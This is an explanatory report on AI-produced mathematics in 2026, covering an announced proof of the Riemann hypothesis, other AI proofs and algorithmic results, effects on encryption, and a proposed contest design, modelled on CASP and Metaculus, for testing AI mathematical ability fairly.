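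Alpöge's proof of 20 November made all these bounds for the zeta function obsolete. It also settled the other problem, because the Riemann hypothesis, together with Brad Rodgers and Tao's earlier proof that Λ can't be negative, implies that Λ is exactly 0. But OpenAI's theorem and Baiying Liu's improvement also cover a family of relatives of the zeta function, the finite-order Hecke L-functions over $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-3})$. Alpöge's Lean theorems don't include all of that family, so the October work is still useful for those functions.

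### How far people have explained the Riemann proof

People certified Alpöge's proof in a day, but two weeks later they could explain only part of it. An outside reading project divides the argument into fourteen components in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In outline, it goes like this:

1. If the zeta function had a zero with real part above 1/2, certain weighted sums over the primes would repeatedly rise far above $\sqrt{x}$.
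2. The proof combines such sums and shows that the combination stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than $\sqrt{x}$ at every point between $Y$ and $Y^{3/2}$, for arbitrarily large values of $Y$.
3. A ceiling of this kind is enough to rule out the zero, by fairly standard analysis.
4. The remaining zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line with real part 1/2. If there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

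Almost all the difficulty is in proving the upper bound. The proof uses chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another.

The guides by outsiders all have a gap at this point. Rubinstein's guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about primes, but that inequality rests on the guide's thirteen unproved statements. Holtz (2026) posted a short derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, on 2 December and stated plainly that it does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs. The reading project checked the final deductions in Lean assuming the ceiling, but for the ceiling itself it mostly pointed to the relevant lines in Alpöge's code. People can now follow the end of the proof, but its central estimate is still largely available only as code.

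That code is now much shorter, mainly because of work by the laboratory that produced it. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote it in two editions, a compact one and a readable one of about 300,000 lines. The Lean community opened a separate repository to clean up the original, which is far too big to add to Mathlib as it stands.

Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of the unpublished prose version as 60,000 pages, which is too long to help a reader. Alpöge first claimed that it was more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted on X that this was a joke.

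Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof. But Fukui notes that the proof hasn't yet gained the fuller acceptance that comes from mathematicians reading and absorbing the argument.

Experts took years to work through Perelman's proof, so the gap after only two weeks is no sign that people will never understand this argument. AI may help them understand it sooner. Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Fukui mentions that AI agents read the whole compact edition. But no human has refereed that reading, and an AI-written explanation is evidence of human understanding only once someone has learned the proof from it.

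### Proofs that people already understand

Other AI proofs were easier to absorb. On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Linear time means that the number of steps is at most a fixed multiple of the number of links. Researchers had wanted such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson quotes the three as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", which was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying those ideas.

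In this case, the first follow-up came with the result. Three people outside OpenAI had worked through the proof before anyone else saw it, and humans had edited the account for human readers. Alpöge's release came with no comparable follow-up.

The algorithm probably won't speed up network planning in practice. A randomized method from 1995 already runs in linear time, and Bernard Chazelle's deterministic one from 2000 is slower than linear only by a slowly growing factor that stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. But the result answers an old question about how fast another algorithm runs. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method that they could prove was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing costs, as the classic version of the problem requires, theirs must run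 in linear time too.

In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial in many yes-or-no variables has low degree, stays between 0 and 1 and isn't almost constant, then at least one variable must have a noticeable effect on its value. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't need exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one.

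The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November. The Quantum Insider (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the startup's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean checked the proof and that human experts went through it and understood it. He had waited for the answer since 2009, so he is not a neutral source, but few people are better placed to say whether an explanation makes sense. Experts can therefore come to understand an AI proof of an important conjecture within weeks.

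Shurui Liu lists other cases in which outsiders explained or studied a result. On 12 August, Alpöge and two colleagues, with Claude's help, announced Hadamard matrices of the twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none had been known. Hadamard matrices are square tables of +1 and −1 in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Egan, Kotsireas, London and Ó Catháin later analyzed how the new matrices are built. Alpöge also posted a 108-page construction, produced by Claude, that answers a 1947 question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere. P. Engel wrote a self-contained exposition, and B. Alexeev formalized the proof in Lean.

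### The Fourier transform and practical use

So far, people have used these results only to do more mathematics. OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform is a better test of practical value, because engineers already have an excellent method and would switch only if the new one were better.

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recorded sound, into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about $n^2$ steps for $n$ samples. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about $n \log n$, and mobile phones and medical scanners depend on it. On 6 October, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the transform, and multiply $n$-digit numbers, in fewer than $n \log n$ steps, though the reduction is far too small to matter in practice. David Harvey, who has worked on fast multiplication for years, wrote in an October note on the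 algorithm that many had believed $n \log n$ to be the best possible for multiplication.

OpenAI went much further on 24 November. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a result, with a Lean proof, for the standard linear-circuit model, in which a computation may only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants. OpenAI proved that the minimum number of operations needed to compute the Fourier transform in this model is about $n\sqrt{\log n}$.

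For a million samples, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so even if the hidden constants were equal, the new method would be only about 4.5 times as fast. New theoretical algorithms usually have much larger constants than established ones, and the model ignores the time spent moving data in and out of memory. Free libraries such as FFTW have also had decades of tuning, so engineers have no more reason to switch than most GCC users had to switch to the AI-built compiler. The theorem is still worth having because it establishes how far anyone could improve the transform in this model, and the compiler didn't establish anything comparable.

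Matrix multiplication is in much the same position. On 24 November, OpenAI also proved that 9/4 is the exact exponent for multiplying large tables of numbers, so the exponent in its October method can't be lowered. Mathematicians consider the algorithms too impractical to use today, according to a summary on *Math*, the AI mathematics page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

When people ask for practical uses, Aaronson replies that these will follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas. There is plenty of precedent for this, although about two centuries passed between Euler's theorem and its use in RSA. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss the results for lack of applications, but it's a forecast, and it depends on the slow work of explaining the ideas.

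### Effects on encryption

AI has already had a practical effect on encryption, though without a new theorem. An RSA key is secure only while nobody can factor a very large number into its two prime factors. The record for factoring the public challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September 2026 with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude 16 days later. As PostQuantum.com (2026) explains in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

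Weis concluded that many organizations with large fleets of such processors could now break 1024-bit keys. By the standard estimate for the number field sieve, the best known factoring method, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, which is within reach of a large data center. A 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number, so these records don't threaten it. Only people still relying on old 1024-bit keys need to act. The agents contributed good engineering, which is closer to writing a compiler than to proving a conjecture.

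New mathematics may soon have a larger effect. Quantum computers could one day break RSA, so companies have begun moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. According to press reports summarized by AIAIAI.FYI, a new Cryptography Incident Review Group had already discussed the findings that month at an invitation-only meeting at MIT.

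By 4 December, the Washington Post was reporting that technology firms were speeding up their encryption upgrades after warnings from the National Security Agency about an AI discovery in mathematics. Nobody has published that discovery, the aggregator labels the story a rumor, and it isn't clear whether the warnings concern Anthropic's findings. Axios noted on 28 November that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption. Two days later, Anthropic announced a theoretical weakness, not a working attack.

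If the Washington Post's report is right, companies are already changing their systems because of an AI mathematics result. They are acting on a warning, because outside cryptographers haven't seen the result and so can't check, simplify or extend it.

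## What track record would settle the question

Nobody has yet run a test that could end the disagreement over AI mathematics. First Proof had only ten problems a round, FrontierMath Erdős scored each model on one attempt per conjecture, and OpenAI itself chose the 4,000 problems behind its October release. Organizers could combine the strengths of all three in one test, but both sides would have to accept the rules before the first run.

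### The parts of the test

| Part | What happens | The doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed in advance | Mathematicians with no ties to the companies choose the list and publish it on the day the attempts begin | The company picked problems that suited its system |
| Named model and budget | Each entrant states the exact version it is running, and all work under the same limits of time and money | The success came from a special version or from enormous spending |
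| Every attempt reported | Crashes, timeouts and declined problems count as unsolved | The company left out its failures |
| Human help logged | Entrants publish every prompt and every message they send during a run | A mathematician steered the search |
| Trusted statement and literature check | Two experts approve each formal statement beforehand, and others search for earlier solutions afterward | The system solved an easier problem or recalled a published proof |
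| Repeated runs | Each system attempts each problem three times | The success was luck |
| A second team | A group outside the company repeats the test with a system it can get for itself | Only the company's own staff can make the system work |
| Review of later use | Specialists follow up every solved problem after one year and again after two | The theorem is true, but nobody can build on it |

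A track record should specify the harness and the prompts as well as the model, because all three affect the outcome. Jiang and colleagues argue that people should evaluate a "versioned workflow", which includes the tools, the proof environment, the computing and any human help. For this purpose, a system whose prompt is rewritten halfway through the test counts as a second system.

How the outsiders choose problems also matters. Bloom looked for the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems, so a mathematician with a more ordinary problem can learn very little from a success rate on his list. The organizers could instead collect several hundred problems from many people, sort them by expected difficulty before giving them to any model, and choose at random from each group. Hard and easy problems would then have separate success rates.

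The main success rate should come from the first run on each problem. The other two runs show how reliable the system is, but they can't replace testing more problems, because three successes on one problem are evidence only about that problem.

The reviews of later use need a comparison group. If outsiders had built on 10% of the AI proofs after two years, nobody could say whether this was low, since many theorems by human mathematicians also go unused. The reviewers should follow a matched group of human-proved theorems from the same fields and year. They should also separate papers that use a proof's method from papers that only cite the theorem.

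### How many problems the test needs

Suppose that one system solves 3% of hard problems and another solves 10%. The organizers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two systems that are equally good. If each system gets its own problems, the number it needs is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.10 - 0.03)^2} \approx 190.$$

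The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The other bracket in the numerator measures how much the two results vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the gap between the two rates, so detecting a smaller gap takes far more problems. Telling 3% from 5% would take about 1,500 problems per system.

With 190 problems each, the weaker system would solve about six and the stronger one about 19. With 68 problems each, as on Bloom's list, the comparison would fail to detect the difference more often than not. Solve rates of 60% and 90% are much easier to tell apart, requiring only about 30 problems per system, but that is still three times as many as First Proof had in a round.

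Two separate samples of 190 would use up 380 good problems, which are hard to find. The organizers can save many of them by giving both systems the same list. The comparison then depends on the problems that only one system solves, because the others don't show which system is better.

In the best case, the stronger system solves everything the weaker one does, plus another 7% of the problems. About 110 shared problems would then be enough, because the organizers could expect about eight that only the stronger system solved. If the two systems were equally good, the first six problems that only one of them solved would all favor the same system only about 3% of the time.

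The saving shrinks if the systems have different strengths. If 1% of the problems are solved only by the weaker system and 8% only by the stronger one, the test needs about 140 problems. If their successes overlap only by chance, it needs slightly more than 190, though both systems still use the same list instead of separate ones.

Closely related problems, such as those about Sidon sets on Adamczewski and Bloom's list, also count for less than the calculation assumes.

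The computing is affordable. At a limit of $300 per attempt, running two systems three times each on 110 problems would cost at most $198,000, less than Adamczewski and Bloom have already spent on one model. For 190 problems, the maximum would be $342,000. Finding enough good problems and people willing to vet them would be much harder.

### What each view predicts

People who think the announced successes are a selected sample should expect a low solve rate once outsiders choose the problems. They could fairly predict about 3% of the hard ones, the best model's rate on Bloom's list in September. People who treat the theorems as a track record should expect at least 10%, because OpenAI has already reported full solutions to about 6% of its own 4,000 problems and models have kept improving. Other thresholds would also be reasonable, but everyone has to agree on them before the test.

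On a test of 190 hard problems, a score of 13 or more would be strong evidence against the 3% prediction. A system with a true rate of 3% would score that high less than 1% of the time, while one with a true rate of 10% would do so about 95% of the time. A score of 9 or fewer would be equally strong evidence against the 10% prediction, and a score of 10, 11 or 12 would not settle the question.

The repeated runs could also produce evidence against either side. If the announced proofs were rare luck, a system should seldom solve the same problem in all three runs. If it did so for at least half the problems it solved on the first run, luck would be very hard to defend as an explanation. If it did so for fewer than one in ten, nobody should call the system production-ready for problems of that difficulty, even if every proof were correct.

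For people who consider a proof unfinished until someone understands it, the reviews matter more than the score. They should predict that after two years, outsiders will have used the methods of AI proofs less than half as often as those of the matched human proofs. If outsiders used both about equally often, the worry that AI produces proofs nobody can absorb would be much weaker. The one-year review would mainly show which proofs people had managed to explain.

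A separate test could show whether the ability extends to work that software can't check: the same models would write open-ended research papers for referees who don't know who wrote them. Kapoor's group should expect the mathematics scores to keep rising while referees keep rejecting the papers. If referees accepted the AI papers about as often as human ones, the gap that worries the group would have closed in at least one field.

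Few people have made numerical predictions so far. Adamczewski predicted from a random sample that the best models would solve about 216 of the 492 little-studied conjectures about integer sequences, with a budget of $200 per conjecture. Anyone could have checked this for less than $100,000, though newer models may already have had access to some of the solutions.

The results would be harder to interpret if a system solved 40% of its maker's chosen problems but only 3% of the outsiders' list. This would confirm that the published successes were misleading, but the system could still be valuable if its makers could predict which problems it would solve. To test this, the organizers could ask each entrant to mark, before starting, the problems it expected to solve. If a company marked 20 and its system solved 15, the system would be dependable for a narrower set of problems, and a mathematician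 whose problem was marked would have good reason to use it.

A steady rise in scores across fresh problem sets would be strong evidence of growing ability, provided the sets didn't get easier. The organizers could check this by running one old open-weight model in every round. If its score rose too, the problems had probably become easier. Three rounds are also too few to establish a trend, because even if nothing had changed, the scores would rise each round about one time in six. With four rounds, the chance falls to one in 24.

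Outsiders solving problems with a released model would be the best evidence that a system is ready for routine use. For example, a university group might solve at least half as many problems as the company's staff on the same budget. If outsiders solved almost none, the company might still have an excellent system, but other mathematicians couldn't rely on it without the company's help.

### How CASP judged AlphaFold

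Biologists have run a contest of this kind, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades researchers tried to calculate that shape from the sequence. CASP entrants do this for proteins whose structures are not yet public.

*Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 2020 round worked. Laboratories told the organizers about structures that they were about to determine or had not yet published, and the organizers released only the sequences. Research groups typically had three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers had 72 hours. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the experimental structures. The round drew more than 67,000 predictions from 97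 groups.

The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted positions of the atoms match the experimental ones. Above 50, the overall fold is usually right. A score of about 90 is roughly as good as experimental error allows. In 2018, the best predictions for the hardest proteins scored just above 60. In 2020, they scored about 85, and about two-thirds of all the targets scored above 90. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 was responsible for most of this improvement, and another group beat it on only four targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the classical problem was solved, at least for single proteins.

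DeepMind's result at CASP was convincing because the contest had years of weaker results on the same scale, and because DeepMind chose neither the proteins nor the assessors. *CASP14* (Moult, 2020) lists what such a contest requires, including many targets, many participants, clear metrics and a gold standard for checking answers. In mathematics, a Lean proof of a vetted statement can serve as the gold standard.

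CASP also let DeepMind run AlphaFold2 itself and submit predictions before the deadline, without handing over the program. An AI company could enter an unreleased model in the same way, though the organizers would have to trust what it told them about the budget and human help. A separate category for systems that run without expert help, like CASP's servers, would show what everyone else could do. In 2020, the servers performed about as well as the best groups of any kind had in 2018, so by this measure they were about two years behind.

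The contest also showed that predictions of how several proteins fit together had improved only a little since 2018. A mathematics test with separate scores for different fields could reveal similar unevenness, which a list of famous theorems hides.

### Six seasons of forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI bots with professional forecasters in six seasons since 2024. Both groups predict the same future events, so nobody can look up the answers, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots by their scores on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions used in the comparison.

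*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

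The gap between the professionals and the bots fell from 20 points to 0.26 in just over a year. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the professionals gave the actual outcome roughly 1.2 times the probability the bots did.

The bots had nearly caught up by spring 2026, although one comparison earlier, in mid-2025, the results from the first four seasons reasonably suggested that they weren't catching up. The 95% confidence interval for the gap was −28.6 to −11.4 in the second quarter of 2025 and −4.9 to 2.4 in spring 2026, so chance is a poor explanation for the change. AI mathematics could improve just as abruptly, which is a reason to hold rounds often and to be careful about extrapolating from the last one.

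The further change from −1.25 to −0.26, by contrast, could easily be due to chance. The summer result also doesn't prove that bots and professionals are equally good. Four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots. A test of AI mathematics should likewise report each system's results separately, because a single score for "AI" would depend heavily on which systems it included.

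### What laboratories should disclose

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company hadn't yet released the results and wanted advice on how to do so. The advisory group is based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and its nine members include the Fields medalists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten.

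According to AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of the group's members about an external advisory board, but they decided to set up an independent group instead. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that the members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the members ask laboratories to disclose the following:

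- The name of the model, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of each result.
- How people came to use AI on that particular problem.
- For a large release, how they chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the models tried and failed to solve.
- Whether a formal proof exists and how much it covers, with a challenge file for Comparator if possible.

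A success rate should cover only problems of comparable difficulty. Otherwise, trying a thousand hopeless problems would make a company look worse than it should, and adding a thousand easy ones would make it look better.

The group also wants laboratories to search the literature and credit earlier ideas, even if the model found them independently. When nobody understands a proof, the group wants the laboratory to help pay for explaining it, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money. The same institutions could fund the reviews of later use.

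OpenAI said its October release drew on this advice, but the company followed only part of it. It published prompts for just ten results and put the papers in its own GitHub repository, although AGMAI had asked for one that no AI laboratory controls. OpenAI said it was still exploring alternatives hosted by the mathematical community.

Full disclosure would answer most of Tao's complaints about the public evidence. But outsiders would also need to set some of the problems, because a company could disclose everything on the list and still have chosen every problem itself.

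AGMAI's members asked laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. The Association for Human Mathematics, a separate group, called this request the central premise of AGMAI's position and accused OpenAI of ignoring it (*AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, 2026).

This complicates any test that includes the strongest systems, because the companies haven't released them. One compromise would be to give unreleased models only problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and to reserve open problems for models that anyone can use. Private models would then not add to the unexplained proofs of open problems. The compromise might still not satisfy AGMAI, since companies would go on testing private models on research mathematics.

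### Objections to the test

Each round uses up the easier problems, so they could run out without a steady supply of new ones. CASP gets its supply from laboratories that keep determining new structures, and mathematicians could likewise contribute theorems they have proved but not yet posted. Open problems are not that scarce either. The ProofCouncil team collected 30 with one appeal, mostly at ETH Zurich, so seven similar appeals would produce more than 190.

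Formal tests also leave out much of mathematics because they only cover problems that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions or short additions to them. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test also gives no credit for proving that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, although mathematicians often regard such a proof as the final answer on the conjecture.

HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems leave out even more, because they accept only answers that a program can check directly, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems may have no answer of the required kind.

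Referees can judge proofs written in ordinary prose, but their time is limited. In First Proof's second round, two or three experts read each of 39 submissions, or roughly 80 to 120 reports in total. If two systems each answered 190 problems, at least 760 reports would be needed. A prose section of 30 problems is more realistic, since its 60 answers would need about as much refereeing as First Proof's second round. Thirty problems would be enough to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 90% one, so the section would need problems that the systems often solve.

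Neither section would measure whether a system can find good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say this is the harder part of much research, and cite Litt's remark that finding the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. So even an excellent score would show only that a system could solve problems chosen by someone else.

Companies replace their models so often that a two-year record of one model would be mostly of historical interest. But with a limit of 72 hours per attempt, three runs in a row take at most nine days, provided that the organizers can run all the problems at once, so a company could have a current score before it released its next model.

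The contest would build a longer record than any single system, as CASP has. DeepMind's 2020 system was entirely different from its 2018 one, but their results were comparable because CASP used the same kind of targets and the same scale. The top bots on Metaculus also change from season to season. Each round shows what the best current systems can do, and the series shows how quickly that is changing. Reviewers would judge the theorems after one and two years, so it wouldn't matter if the model that proved them had been retired.

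The most serious objection is that one very hard success can be strong evidence by itself. Suppose one person thinks a system can solve one famous problem in ten, and another thinks one in a thousand. If the system then solves one, how much they should change their minds depends on how many it tried.

| Famous problems tried | Chance of at least one success at 1 in 10 | Chance at 1 in 1,000 | How many times likelier at the higher rate |
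|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 65 |
| 30 | 96% | 3% | 32 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1.6 |

Solving one obscure conjecture is weak evidence, because a company could have tried a thousand and announced only the one it solved. But there aren't a thousand problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute had only six open problems on its prize list at the start of 2026. Even if Anthropic had tried 30 problems of similar standing and failed on all the others, the proof would still be about 32 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

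The objection is therefore right about the hardest problems. The Riemann proof is strong evidence that Claude, working with Alpöge, had a far better chance of solving such problems than most people would have expected at the start of the year. Unreported repeated runs could weaken this evidence. The proof also can't show how much a mathematician without Alpöge's training should expect to pay for an answer to a less famous question.
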